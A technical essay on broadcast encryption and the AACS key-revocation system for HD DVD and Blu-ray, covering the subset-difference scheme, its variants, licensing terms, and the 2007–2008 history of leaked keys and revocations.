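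The theorem holds for a coalition of any size, even all N devices, as long as the center has revoked every member. But its bound on an attacker's success grows with the number of subsets in the collection, so with 129 billion subsets the guarantee is much weaker than 128-bit keys suggest. This looseness is in the proof and does not imply an attack. The theorem doesn't cover corrupted devices that the center hasn't revoked, which can read everything.

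### Getting below the information-theoretic bound

Luby and Staddon proved in *Combinatorial Bounds for Broadcast Encryption* that short messages force devices to store many keys. Subset difference does better than their bound because it falls outside their model.

In the schemes considered here, a single key from the center's list is enough to read the message, and revoked devices hold none of the keys on the list. The center may use at most m encryptions to revoke r devices. Each possible set of r revoked devices therefore has a list of at most m keys, and there are as many lists as there are ways to choose r devices out of N.

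A result in combinatorics, the sunflower lemma of Erdős and Rado, guarantees that a large family of small sets contains many sets that overlap in one common core and nowhere else. Pick one of the lists in such a sunflower. Its r revoked devices hold none of its keys, so they hold nothing from the core. But every other list in the sunflower belongs to a different revoked set, and leaves at least one of these r devices in good standing. That device must hold a key from the part of the list outside the core. Those parts don't overlap, so the r devices between them need a different key for every other list, and at least one device holds an r-th of the total. Writing C(N,r) for the number of possible revoked sets, some device stores at least

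(C(N,r)^(1/m) / m − 1) / r

keys.

For one revocation and one encryption, the bound is N − 1 keys per device, which is over two billion for N = 2³¹. For two revocations and three encryptions, it is about 220,000. The subset difference method covers both cases with 497 stored values per device. This is consistent with Luby and Staddon's bound, which assumes that devices store the keys themselves and not material for computing them. Each subset difference device does have billions of usable keys, as the bound requires, but it derives them when it needs them.

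The bound weakens quickly as r grows. With eight revocations and fifteen encryptions it is below 497, and for a thousand revocations it is too weak to be useful. But a real system must handle every r with the same stored secrets, so the bound for a single revocation rules out independent keys for any scheme that matches the 2r − 1 message length.

The drawback is that the scheme's security now depends on a pseudorandom generator. Naor and colleagues consider this natural, since encrypting the session key already relies on similar computational assumptions.

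The message must at least reveal which devices are revoked, since anyone with all the devices could test which of them can read it. For a thousand out of 2³¹ devices, that takes about 22,500 bits, or 2.8 kilobytes, against at most 32 kilobytes for subset difference. *Symmetric-Key Broadcast Encryption* cites earlier work showing that the message has to grow in proportion to r if the number of keys per device grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the size of the system. In *Lower Bounds for Subset Cover Based Broadcast Encryption*, Austrin and Kreitz (2008) proved lower bounds for a large class of subset-cover schemes, including all those then known that use pseudorandom generators. Existing constructions match these bounds up to small constants, so later designs in this class could trade storage against message length but not greatly reduce both.

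### Trading message length for storage

A player has to keep its labels in protected memory, and most of the variants aim to reduce them.

Naor and colleagues themselves suggest dropping all subsets that start in the top h levels of the tree. This splits the tree into 2ʰ separate trees, so a device stores (log N − h)(log N − h + 1)/2 labels and the message grows by at most 2ʰ entries. With 31 levels and h = 9, the message has at most 512 extra entries and a device stores 253 labels, which is also the number of device keys in an AACS player.

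Halevy and Shamir's layered subset difference scheme of 2002 relies on splitting a difference in two. For example, the set "0–7 minus leaf 2" is the union of "0–7 minus 0–3" and "0–3 minus leaf 2". Halevy and Shamir mark some levels of the tree as special. A device stores labels for subsets that start at a special level, and for subsets that start elsewhere but end no lower than the next special level down. Any other subset splits at that special level into one subset of each kind.

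The message at most doubles, to 4r − 2 entries, while storage on each device falls from order log² N to order log¹·⁵ N. In a tree of 31 levels with a special level every six levels from the root, a device stores 172 secrets instead of 497. With a thousand revocations, the largest possible message grows from 32 to 64 kilobytes. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar's *Concrete Analysis and Trade-Offs for the (Complete Tree) Layered Subset Difference Broadcast* describes other ways to place the layers, each with a different trade-off between message size and storage.

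Two other variants concern the shape of the tree. A binary tree with all its leaves on one level has a power-of-two number of leaves, so a system with, say, 1.2 billion devices must add imaginary ones to fill the tree. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar instead use a complete tree, whose bottom level can be partly full. The labels work almost as before, and existing software needs little change. They found that the imaginary devices make the average message longer for practical sizes.

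Naor and colleagues treat every unassigned place in the tree as revoked until the center assigns it. Otherwise, someone with a revoked player could keep old recordings of a broadcast, buy a new player and decrypt them with its keys. If the center assigns places in order, the unused ones form one continuous block, and excluding them adds at most log N revocations. This precaution doesn't work for discs, because a film on sale today also has to play in next year's players.

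*Tree Based Symmetric Key Broadcast Encryption* (Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, 2013) gives each node k children instead of two. The worst-case message still has 2r − 1 entries when few devices are revoked. In the paper's experiments, the average message got shorter as k increased for the numbers of revocations expected in pay television. With more than 1,024 devices, a tree with three children per node needs fewer stored keys than a binary tree, while larger values of k need more.

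A year later Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2014), in *Reducing Communication Overhead of the Subset Difference Scheme*, kept the binary tree but attached small extra trees to its nodes, so that more subsets have their own keys. This makes the message usually shorter than with plain subset difference, and never longer.

### Devices that are online, and senders without secret keys

Devices with a reliable connection can use a simpler scheme, the logical key hierarchy, which networks use for group messages. It also puts a key on every node of a tree, but when a member leaves, the center replaces the keys that member knew and sends the replacements to everyone else. A device that misses an update can't follow later ones without help. Revoking r members takes about 2r log N encryptions in total, and each device may have to process many of them. Lotspiech, Naor and Naor proposed subset difference for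 these networks too, because it lets a device that has been offline for a month read the next message without catching up.

In both tree methods, the sender needs the same secret keys as the devices. That works well when one agency prepares every media key block. If many parties must be able to send, or the sender isn't trusted with keys that can decrypt, the center can give each subset a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting.

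Naor and colleagues saw that the obstacle is the list of public keys, which needs one entry per subset, or 4.3 billion for complete subtrees and 129 billion for subset difference. They noted that identity-based encryption, in which a name can serve as a public key, would remove the list for complete subtrees, since a sender would need only the name of a node. It does not work directly for subset difference, where devices must also derive one private key from another. Dodis and Fazio solved this with a hierarchical form of identity-based encryption that allows such derivation.

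Lee, Koo and colleagues avoid derivation in *Public-Key Revocation and Tracing Schemes with Subset Difference Methods Revisited* (2014). For a subset S(i,j), they group all the nodes below i at the same depth as j, and exclude only j. Each device holds a key for the node in that group that lies on its own path. It can decrypt if the group matches and its node is not the excluded one, which is true exactly when the device belongs to S(i,j). The table gives their comparison as orders of growth, without constant factors. The last row is a scheme by Boneh, Gentry and Waters that doesn't use subset covers.

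| Public-key scheme | Message | Private key | Public key | Allows tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete subtree with identity-based encryption | r log(N/r) | log N | constant | yes |
| Dodis and Fazio, with layered subsets | r | log²·⁵ N | log N | yes |
| Lee and colleagues, with layered subsets | r | log¹·⁵ N | constant | yes |
| Boneh, Gentry and Waters | constant | constant | N | no |

The constant message size in the last row excludes the list of who may read the message. A receiver also needs that list, which takes at least the 2.8 kilobytes calculated above for a thousand revocations. A public key that grows with N is a heavy burden for a small device in a system of billions of devices.

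Lee and colleagues' scheme matches the secret-key version in message length and in how its storage grows, but each device must do slower elliptic-curve arithmetic. Its security proof also depends on an assumption they introduced for the purpose, which they supported only with an argument about an idealized attacker who cannot exploit how the curve is represented. The secret-key methods need only a good block cipher and a pseudorandom generator built from it.

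## The media key block on a Blu-ray disc, and why it protects only new discs

AACS LA builds its media key blocks with the subset difference method, which uses a tree with a place for each 31-bit device number. A player's device keys are what Naor and colleagues called labels.

Under AACS LA's specification, a player can compute the key of every node in the largest tree except those on the path from its own leaf to the root. To revoke one player, AACS LA encrypts the media key under the key of that player's leaf, which every other player can compute. Two colluding players can defeat this scheme, which is Fiat and Naor's first, so AACS LA also gives every subtree a separate set of keys. To revoke several players, it uses several subtrees and excludes one player, or one run of neighboring players, from each.

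### Finding the right entry

The block lists the subset differences it uses, then the encrypted media keys in the same order. Each subset difference is the subtree under a node u minus the subtree under a node v, and takes 5 bytes to describe.

Four of these bytes hold the uv number, whose binary digits give the turns from the root to v, with 0 for left and 1 for right. A final 1 marks the end of the path, and zeros fill the remaining places. The fifth byte gives the number of digits at the end of the uv number to ignore when looking for u. The node u doesn't need a separate number because it lies on the path to v.

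The player writes its own position in the same way, as its device number followed by a 1. If D is this number, and m_u and m_v are masks that blank out the digits below u and v, the entry applies to the player when

(D AND m_u) = (uv AND m_u) and (D AND m_v) ≠ (uv AND m_v).

The first condition holds if the player is below u, and the second if it is not below v. In the eight-device tree from the previous section, the set "0–3 minus device 2" has the uv number 0101. The first digit identifies u, and the first three identify v.

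| Device | Its number D | First digit (u is 0) | First three digits (v is 010) | Does the entry apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0111 | same | different | yes |
| 2 | 0101 | same | same | no, device 2 is revoked |
| 6 | 1101 | different | different | no, device 6 needs another entry |

A player can run this test on every subset difference in the list, or use an index that gives a starting point for each range of device numbers.

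### From a device key to the media key

Once the player has found its entry, it computes the media key in four steps:

1. It picks the stored device key that belongs to the same u and to a node on the path to v, which may be v itself.
2. If that node is above v, the player works its way down with AES-G3, AACS's version of Naor and colleagues' tripling generator. AES-G3 decrypts three consecutive numbers under the key and combines each result with the number by exclusive-or. The left and right outputs are the device keys of the two children, and the next digit of the uv number determines which one the player needs.
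3. At v, the player runs AES-G3 once more and keeps the middle output, the processing key.
4. It decrypts the 16-byte entry with the processing key and combines the result with the uv number by exclusive-or. This gives the media key.

Because the last step uses the uv number, every entry encrypts a different value. As in CPRM, this prevents an attacker who knows the media key from testing one guessed key against all the entries at once.

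Most standalone players need a further step. Their entry decrypts to a precursor, which they turn into the media key by applying AES-G with key conversion data, a second value read from the disc. AACS LA requires this for players that are not PC-based and whose makers don't renew the keys regularly. A thief who extracts device keys from such a player can't use them directly in a PC program, which doesn't have the conversion data. In slides for a 2007 talk at the Chaos Computer Club, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, wrote that PC drives did not read the conversion data and that the details of how players obtained it were secret. The EFF listed extracting this data among the things that could break AACS permanently.

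Like CPRM's block, this one also has a fixed pattern for checking the media key. AACS LA signs the whole block, and a player must refuse to use the media key if the signature is wrong.

When a revoked player reaches the end of the list without finding its entry, AACS LA lets the maker decide what the owner sees. This is common for software players whose makers renew the keys regularly, because an out-of-date copy will be revoked. AACS LA asks that the update be as seamless as possible.

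### 253 keys and 512 subtrees

AACS LA gives each player 253 device keys, which matches the variant by Naor and colleagues that omits the subsets starting in the top nine levels of the tree. This would leave 2⁹ = 512 separate subtrees of 4,194,304 devices each. Each subtree has 22 levels, so a player would need 22 × 23 / 2 = 253 keys. No other division fits, since a player would need 276 keys with 256 subtrees and 231 with 1,024.

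In its specification, AACS LA doesn't state the number of subtrees, but an appendix on numbering the device keys supports this reading. There, AACS LA notes that most applications use fewer keys than a full tree would require, because the keys for large subtrees do not exist.

Others have interpreted the 253 keys differently. Sui (2008), in *A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems*, inferred that the whole tree had 22 levels, but had found no authoritative figure. The Chaos Computer Club slides gave Lotspiech's figure of 2³¹ devices, followed by the guess "maybe 2²² for now?". A single tree with 22 levels would have room for only 4.2 million players, far below the billion or more that Jin and Lotspiech expected, and nine of the 31 bits in the device number would serve no purpose. A tree divided into 512 subtrees fits both the 253 keys and the 31-bit number.

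Dividing the tree into 512 subtrees adds a fixed amount of data to every disc, because the media key block needs an entry for each subtree even if AACS LA has revoked no players. Each entry takes 21 bytes (5 to describe the subset and 16 for the encrypted key), so the 512 entries take 10,752 bytes.

AACS LA can reach this minimum only by leaving one place in each subtree unassigned. Sui's formula for a tree with 22 levels gives 254 keys, including one for the case where nobody is revoked. An AACS player has only 253 and lacks a key for a complete subtree, so AACS LA must always exclude something. Excluding the unassigned place takes one entry per subtree. Without an unassigned place, AACS LA needs two entries per subtree, one for each half, and the minimum doubles to 21,504 bytes.

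In exchange, each player stores 4,048 bytes of secret keys instead of 7,952. Protected memory in a player is expensive, while 10,752 bytes is less than a two-millionth of a 25-gigabyte disc. The division also limits the computation a player needs to reach the media key to at most 22 runs of AES-G3 and one decryption.

If AACS LA already excludes an unassigned place in each subtree, the first revocation in a subtree does not make the block larger. AACS LA excludes the revoked player instead of the unassigned place, whose keys nobody has. Up to 512 revocations could fit into the minimum block if each fell in a different subtree.

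For larger numbers of revocations, AACS LA gives an average of 1.28 encryptions per revocation, close to the 1.25 in Naor and colleagues' simulations. Each encryption takes 21 bytes, so revoking a player takes about 27 bytes, and a megabyte holds about 39,000 revocations. This is not an upper limit, because players must be able to process longer blocks. AACS LA compares the size to that of a certificate revocation list, which names the banned devices. AACS LA's own lists of this kind use 8 bytes per entry, so revoking a player through the key tree takes a little over three times as much space.

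### How a new block reaches the shops

For each title, or set of titles that share a disc, AACS LA gives the replicator a media key block and the matching media key.

The block begins with a version number. AACS LA starts at 1 and reserves 0 for test blocks. It adds one each time it changes the revocations, so a higher number means more recent revocation information.

A new media key block reaches customers only on discs pressed with it. Discs already in warehouses, shops and living rooms keep their old block. A player processes whatever block is on the disc, even an old one, because rejecting old blocks would make every existing disc unplayable after the next revocation.

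### Why the back catalogue stays open

After AACS LA revokes a player, the media key blocks on earlier discs still contain an entry that the player can decrypt, and AACS LA cannot remove it from a pressed disc. Someone who extracts the player's device keys can therefore, at any time, decrypt every disc made before the revocation.

If an attacker breaks a new player, its keys also open discs older than the player, even the first Blu-ray discs ever made, because the media key blocks on those discs also cover places in the tree that were still unassigned. The only exceptions are discs whose blocks already excluded that player's place in the tree.

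A stolen processing key is more limited, because it fits only one subset difference. But all entries in a block lead to the same media key, so one processing key opens every disc whose block has the matching entry. AACS LA has no reason to change that entry until it revokes a device in the same subtree. Sui reports that in February 2007 attackers recovered two processing keys from the memory of a software player. AACS LA had not yet revoked any device, so it had used these keys to encrypt the media key of every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc released until then. Later blocks excluded them, but the keys still worked on films from the formats' first year.

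Pressing an old film again with a new media key block does little to protect it. The stolen keys don't work on the new copies, but the old copies are still in circulation, and an attacker needs only one of them. A replicator may also use the same title key for all copies of a film. If the new pressing keeps that title key, an attacker can recover it from an old copy and use it to decrypt a new one.

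Forward-only revocation protects the owner of a revoked player, who can still watch discs bought before the revocation. If revocation also blocked stolen keys from decrypting old discs, the owner of the player those keys came from could no longer watch them either.

AACS LA has two ways to bring newer revocations to media already sold. The first applies to titles that need permission from a server, such as bonus material on a disc. The server can send a newer media key block along with the encrypted title key. The player must then process both blocks and combine the two media keys by exclusive-or before it can compute the volume key. A player revoked in the newer block fails, even if the block on the disc doesn't revoke it. This doesn't help with films that play offline, because everything needed to decrypt them is already on the disc.

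The second applies to recordable discs, on which AACS LA requires newer blocks to replace older ones "when appropriate". Recorders compare version numbers to tell which block is newer. After an update, the recorder has to encrypt the recordings' keys again, as in CPRM, although CPRM left the update itself optional.

### Lists that old equipment remembers

Players and drives do store some revocation information. In its Chaos Computer Club slides, the EFF counted four revocation mechanisms in AACS: the key tree and separate lists of revoked hosts, drives and content. A newly bought disc can update the lists in old equipment.

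On a PC, the drive reads the disc and the player program, called the host, plays the film. Each has a certificate, signed by AACS LA, that contains an identification number. Before playing a film, the drive and the host exchange certificates, and each checks whether the other's number is on a revocation list. If both pass, they agree on a shared key. The drive then sends the host the film's Volume ID, with a check value so that the host can detect tampering. The media key is useless without the Volume ID, so a thief with stolen device keys also has to complete this step.

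AACS LA puts the host and drive revocation lists in the media key block, and both share its version number. When someone inserts a disc, the drive compares the block's version with that of the host revocation list it has stored. If the disc has the newer list, the drive checks AACS LA's signature on it and stores it before ejecting the disc. The host does the same with the drive revocation list. The drive and host must each reserve at least 32 kilobytes for their list, enough for about 4,000 entries. A single entry can cover a range of up to 65,536 ID numbers.

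Host revocation therefore works on old discs too. If AACS LA revokes a player program and the owner of an old drive then inserts a new film, the drive will no longer give that program the Volume ID of any disc, including those bought years earlier. Inserting an older disc doesn't undo this, because the drive keeps the list with the highest version number.

An attacker can get around the host list in several ways. A drive that has never read a newer disc will still accept a revoked host. The EFF slides mention modified drives as another way to get access, and report that someone obtained a new host key every few months. Replicators may also use one Volume ID for every copy of a film, in which case anyone who has read the ID from one copy can publish it.

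AACS LA later added bus encryption, which protects the film on its way from the drive to the host. A drive with this feature adds a layer of encryption to the parts of the film that the replicator has flagged, whether or not a host has authenticated itself. A program therefore needs a host certificate even if it already has the title key. The drive also won't work with hosts that don't support bus encryption, so an old player program can stop working with a new drive even if AACS LA never revoked it. Discs made before this change don't have the flags, so the drive sends their contents without the extra layer.

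The content revocation list, by contrast, applies to standalone players as well as PCs. AACS LA can use it to revoke titles, servers that authorize legal copies, and individual recordable discs whose identifiers someone has cloned.

Replicators must put the latest content revocation list on new discs, as far as their normal production cycles allow. Each title's certificate also specifies the oldest version of the list that may accompany it, and players must refuse a disc with an older list. Players set aside at least 128 kilobytes for the list, enough for about 16,000 entries, and keep the latest version they have read. A new disc can therefore make an old player reject a disc its owner already has.

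| Mechanism | Revokes | Enforced by | Effect on discs already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key tree in the media key block | device keys | the encryption on the disc | none |
| Host revocation list | player programs on PCs | the drive | the drive refuses the program for all discs |
| Drive revocation list | PC drives | the player program | the program refuses the drive for all discs |
| Content revocation list | titles, copy servers, cloned recordable discs | every licensed player | the player refuses the listed discs |

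AACS LA could not use a stored list to stop stolen device keys from opening old discs. Each list works only if licensed equipment, such as a drive that rejects revoked programs, enforces it. Someone with stolen device keys can use them in a program that ignores every list. To open an old disc, that program needs only the keys, the Volume ID and the data on the disc, and the disc has no way to block it.

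## Unique and shared device keys: who is cut off by a revocation

Each place in AACS LA's key tree stands for one set of device keys, and AACS LA can revoke one set without affecting any other. This disables every player that holds the set, which may be one player or many, because AACS LA's specification allows devices to have unique sets or share them.

The tree can exclude a compromised device without excluding others only if each device has its own keys. If a million copies of a program contain the same set of keys, they all occupy one place in the tree. Revoking that place takes no more disc space than revoking a single standalone player, but it disables all million copies, even if the keys leaked from only one.

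### Two kinds of device keys

AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), the license for companies that make players, drives and discs, lets a player maker choose between two kinds of keys. The prices below are for players that also need a certificate to communicate with a PC drive.

| | Type A | Type C |
|---|---|---|
| Use | a separate key set for each device | the same key set in many copies |
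| AACS LA's label | enhanced robustness | proactive renewal |
| Price | 10 cents per device | $3,500 a year for up to 100,000 copies, $12,000 for up to a million, at most $60,000 |
| Keys per order | 1,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 10 |

Each order costs another $500. For a million copies a year, Type A keys cost $110,000 and Type C keys cost $12,500. Shared keys are cheaper above about 35,000 copies a year.

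Ten cents is very little on a program that sells for tens of dollars, so price alone probably doesn't explain why software makers share keys. The labels in the table suggest a likelier reason. A maker can either protect its keys well enough to leave them in place for the life of the player, or replace them regularly. Protecting keys is hard in an ordinary program, because the computer's owner can inspect its memory. Attackers found the 2007 processing keys in a software player's memory.

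A software maker could limit the damage by spreading its copies over several sets of device keys. A hundred sets would take ten orders, or $5,000 in order fees, and with a million copies each set would serve 10,000 owners. Splitting the copies this way helps if an attacker extracts one set and stops there. It helps much less if a flaw lets attackers read the keys from any copy, because they can install another copy and extract the next set. Each time AACS LA revoked a set, it would cut off another 10,000 honest owners.

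### Keys that expire on a schedule

AACS LA eventually revokes every shared key set, even if nobody has stolen it. It does so in the first regularly scheduled media key block it issues 17 months or more after delivering the set to the maker. Intel holds a patent on this kind of revocation. *Proactive forced renewal of content protection implementations* (Ripley and Traw, 2008) describes a system that produces revocation data after a security compromise or periodically without one.

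A maker that uses shared keys must provide a way to replace them, such as a software download that isn't unduly burdensome for the user. The program must still be able to receive new keys after its old ones have expired, and it must stop using the old keys once it has the new ones.

The 17 months start when the maker receives the keys, not when a customer buys the program. If AACS LA delivers a set in January 2022, the set is due for expiry in June 2023, and a customer who buys a copy in December 2022 has about six months before needing an update. AACS LA doesn't require makers to update every copy in time, since the keys expire anyway, but it warns them that slow updates will leave customers with players that can't play films. If a maker has gone out of business or dropped the program, its customers may never get new keys.

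In return, scheduled expiry works even against thieves who publish only the keys of individual films, which leaves little evidence of which key set they stole. New discs stop working with that set no more than a little over 17 months after AACS LA issued it, and the thief then has to break the updated program.

AACS LA also lets makers ship a program without device keys. The customer receives the keys when activating it online. A program that came with a new PC can therefore start with recent keys, even if the PC spent a year in a warehouse.

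### Notice before a revocation

AACS LA may revoke a key set before its scheduled expiry if someone has cloned, published, stolen or extracted the keys, or has used a player to extract or distribute secret keys or title keys. If copies of a player program share a key set, one copy used this way is enough to justify revoking the set. AACS LA must also revoke keys when a court or another competent authority, including the US National Security Agency, orders it, and in that case it doesn't have to consult the maker.

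AACS LA can also revoke keys before a leak if it finds one imminent, but this is harder. If the risk comes from a product flaw, someone must have confirmed the flaw and be able to demonstrate a concrete way to exploit it. If the maker objects, AACS LA must also convince an arbitrator that the flaw breaks its rules for product design. It cannot use revocation as a general penalty for breach of contract.

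A large film studio or player maker can start the revocation process with a sworn affidavit, or AACS LA can start it itself. Makers with shared keys then get much more time than makers with unique keys.

| Step | Unique keys | Shared keys |
|---|---|---|
| Maker answers the first notice | within 15 days | within 15 days |
| If it doesn't answer, AACS LA sends a second notice | 10 more days | 10 more days |
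| AACS LA holds back the new media key block | no fixed wait | 60 days |
| AACS LA may wait longer if the maker proposes a workable fix | up to 90 days | up to 90 days |
| Discs with the new block stay off sale | 30 days, if the case went to arbitration | 30 days |

If a maker agrees on the fifteenth day, AACS LA can immediately send out a block revoking a unique set. For a shared set, the first disc with the new block can't go on sale until 105 days after the first notice, or 195 days if AACS LA grants the full extension. During the 90 days that apply with or without an extension, the maker must make a good-faith effort to replace the keys in a substantial majority of its products. Studios may keep selling discs with the old block in the meantime.

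A maker that objects goes to arbitration in New York, where the party seeking revocation must prove its case. The arbitrator aims to finish within a month and may decide only whether one of the permitted grounds exists. The maker cannot use the number of honest customers who would lose access as a defense, because AACS LA takes account of them through the waiting periods.

After the revocation, the maker has ten days from receiving the new block to certify that the block stops the affected product. Unless the maker can show that the keys came from somewhere else, it must also pay an approved expert to look for the flaw, then fix whatever the expert finds. AACS LA can refuse to fill the maker's orders for new keys until it does. Without these duties, a software maker could replace the stolen keys with new ones in the same vulnerable program.

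### WinDVD and PowerDVD

In 2007 AACS LA revoked shared keys that attackers had extracted from two PC players, Corel's WinDVD and CyberLink's PowerDVD. Owners of the affected versions had to update them to watch newly released films, whether or not they had ever copied a disc. Corel and CyberLink released downloadable versions with new keys, and AACS LA publicly described the change as a simple online update.

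Corel told WinDVD customers that without the update the program would stop playing protected HD DVD and Blu-ray films but would still play ordinary DVDs. Revoking device keys doesn't affect old discs, so the warning seems too broad unless AACS LA also put WinDVD on the host revocation list.

For most customers the harm was probably a download and some annoyance. It was greater for anyone who didn't hear about the update or whose computer was not online, because a film bought in a shop would fail to play. The update put new keys in a program that attackers already knew how to examine, so honest customers had to update again whenever attackers broke the new version.

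### One owner or a whole model

Replacing a standalone player's keys every 17 months would be impractical, because the player may never be online. AACS LA doesn't need to do this if each player has a unique set of keys. If an attacker opens one player and publishes its keys, AACS LA can revoke that player alone, and only its owner, who is often the attacker, loses access.

Revoking individual devices works less well when a flaw affects a whole model. An attacker who knows how to extract the keys can buy another player after each revocation. Each revocation takes little disc space, but it comes only after the keys have leaked. To get ahead of the attacker, the licensing authority would have to revoke the whole model, which also takes little disc space if the players have neighboring places in the tree. But every honest owner of the model would then need new keys, and many of these players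 have no convenient way to get them. Unique keys thus limit the damage when a leak comes from one device, but they don't solve the problem of a shared design flaw, which also matters for generations of AI chips.

When AACS LA investigates a leak, it goes by implementation rather than by player model. It treats two models with different cases but the same internal protection as one implementation, and a single model with chips from several suppliers as more than one. The expert has to examine each implementation that used the revoked keys, which follows the flaw more closely than going by model number would.

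### Did concern for honest owners delay revocation?

In 2007, the first discs to revoke the leaked keys were due about three months after the first player key appeared online. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributed the delay partly to the license with player makers.

The terms of the 2022 agreement are consistent with this. The fixed 60-day wait applies only to shared keys and is meant to let makers update most of their customers. Adding the 30 days before sale gives 90 days, about as long as the 2007 delay. That match is suggestive, but in 2007 AACS LA was licensing makers under an earlier, interim agreement, whose periods may have been different.

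Some of the three months would have passed even if every program had had its own keys, because AACS LA has to work out which keys leaked and notify the maker, and replicators have to press and ship discs with the new block.

AACS LA has also shown that it will cut off honest owners. Its 2007 revocation disabled every copy that its owner hadn't updated, and its scheduled expiry does the same to customers whose keys have not leaked. Concern for honest owners seems to have postponed revocation without preventing it. The delay still did lasting harm, because every film released in the meantime stayed open to the stolen keys.

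This explanation hardly applies to standalone players. Each has its own set of device keys, so revoking one set harms almost nobody, and AACS LA doesn't have to delay. If it was slow to revoke such a player, the more likely reason is that it didn't know which player's keys had leaked.

### Ultra HD players and Intel's enclaves

Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format released in 2016, uses a newer version of AACS. To play these discs on a PC, a program needed stronger protection than ordinary software could give. CyberLink's PowerDVD relied on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of some Intel processors. SGX runs part of a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the computer, including the operating system, is not supposed to read.

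An enclave can also prove its identity to a server through attestation, in which the processor signs a statement about the enclave's code and the security version of the processor's firmware. Intel's attestation service checks the signature and reports whether the machine has the latest security fixes. The company that requested the check then decides whether to trust the machine. This lets a player maker withhold keys from a machine with known weaknesses, earlier than it could be cut off through a media key block.

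Researchers had found many ways to read data out of SGX enclaves, and Intel had responded with a series of updates. In *SGX.Fail* (2022), Stephan van Schaik and colleagues surveyed these attacks and examined how well the updates protected two commercial products, including PowerDVD. They found that PowerDVD accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date, so an attacker could deliberately leave a machine unpatched and still have it treated as a trusted player.

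CyberLink had a strong reason to accept out-of-date machines. The fixes often come in the firmware of the motherboard or laptop, so the owner can't get them from CyberLink and may have to install them by hand. The manufacturer may publish them months after Intel does, or never for an older model. Refusing all out-of-date machines would have locked out many customers who had bought the right processor, drive and discs but had no fix to install. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that slow updates and a complicated manual process forced vendors to trade security against usability.

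In 2007, Corel could repair WinDVD itself and give every customer a new key set. CyberLink could update PowerDVD, but the weakness was in the processor that ran its enclave, so it depended on Intel and the computer's manufacturer for the repair. CyberLink could use attestation to identify the machines at risk, but not to separate attackers from ordinary owners, because an unpatched machine looks the same in either case.

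Intel later dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the eleventh generation of Core. Owners who replaced their PCs lost Ultra HD playback even though no one had revoked their keys, and CyberLink advised customers who wanted to keep playback to stay with an older processor.

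## How long AACS revocation took

The first HD DVD films went on sale in April 2006 and the first Blu-ray films in June. In the last week of December, a programmer calling himself Muslix64 posted a program named BackupHDDVD on Doom9, a forum for video hobbyists. *HD not cracked after all*, in Video Business, reported that he had used it to copy *Full Metal Jacket*, *Van Helsing* and a few other films to his hard drive. The program needed each film's title key, and software players left those keys in the PC's memory.

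Over the next 20 months AACS LA issued a series of new media key blocks, and attackers kept opening them. The table lists the rounds for which both sides' moves have at least approximate dates. A dash marks an announcement with no known date.

| What leaked | When | AACS LA's response | New discs on sale | Attackers open the new block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title keys of single films | 26–28 December 2006 | confirms the attack, late January 2007 | 22 May 2007 (version 3) | 17 May 2007 |
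| Processing key for version 1 | 11 February 2007 | announces new keys for software players, 6 April | 22 May 2007 (version 3) | 17 May 2007 |
| WinDVD device keys | 24 February 2007 | announces new keys for software players, 6 April | 22 May 2007 (version 3) | 17 May 2007 |
| Keys for version 3 | 17 May 2007 in a commercial program, 23 May in public | revokes the public key, 7 September | October 2007 (version 4) | about 30 October 2007 |
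| Keys for version 4 | about 30 October 2007 | — | April 2008 (version 7) | 11 April 2008 |
| Keys for version 7 | 11 April 2008 | — | 26 August 2008 (version 8) | 26 August 2008 |

Sources disagree about some of these dates. Sui dates the spring 2007 announcement to 16 April, the date on AACS LA's *Response to Reports of Attacks on AACS Technology* (2007), but that notice was a reissue with updated links. Corel's message to WinDVD customers, which matome copied to a film forum in *Mandatory WinDVD software patch* (2007), is dated 6 April. A week later, Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) was already discussing AACS LA's announcement.

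CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection* names the American HD DVD of *Transformers* and the *Spider-Man* Blu-rays as the discs that carried version 4 of the media key block. On 11 October, Doom9's *News Archive* reported that it was unclear whether anyone had cracked version 4 yet, so it probably lasted about two weeks after the discs went on sale. Engadget's *SlySoft stays one step ahead of AACS* (2008) reported that the first version 7 discs were expected at the end of April, but other records have them on sale by 6 April. On either date, version 7 protected new discs for at most five days.

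Later dates are less useful. Hobbyists published the processing keys for versions 9 and 10 on 20 March 2009, about six months after version 9 discs appeared, but a commercial program may have opened the same discs much earlier. By March 2018, candela (2018), a Doom9 member who collected the blocks, had found 56 of the first 64 versions, or about one every eleven weeks over twelve years. Many must have been scheduled expiries of shared keys, so the pace doesn't measure how fast AACS LA reacted to leaks. Version numbers are also unreliable for Ultra HD discs. According to mike admin, in *AACS versions and revisions*, AACS 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 use independent keys, and AACS LA can revoke a device in one branch and leave it working in another under the same version number.

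### One processing key for every disc

On 11 February 2007 a Doom9 member called Arnezami published a processing key that opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. (Sui counts two such keys.) Princeton CITP's *AACS*, one of a series of blog posts, explained that all the discs examined so far listed the same 512 processing keys. Any one of those keys was therefore enough to open them all. The number matches the 512 subtrees into which AACS LA appears to have divided its key tree.

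AACS LA could have varied the list from film to film, for example by dividing the players in each subtree into two sets instead of one and choosing a different division for each film. The block would have grown from about 11 to about 22 kilobytes, and a stolen processing key would usually have unlocked only one film. The variation would also have narrowed down which player the key came from. But it would not have delayed attackers for long in 2007. Thirteen days after the processing key appeared, attackers published device keys from WinDVD, and anyone with device keys can compute whichever processing key a disc requires.

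The version 3 processing key, posted on 23 May, opened the new discs as a group, and HITB expected it to work on further releases for some time (*Latest AACS Processing Key released*, 2007). In February, Princeton CITP had wrongly expected processing keys to lose most of their value on future discs.

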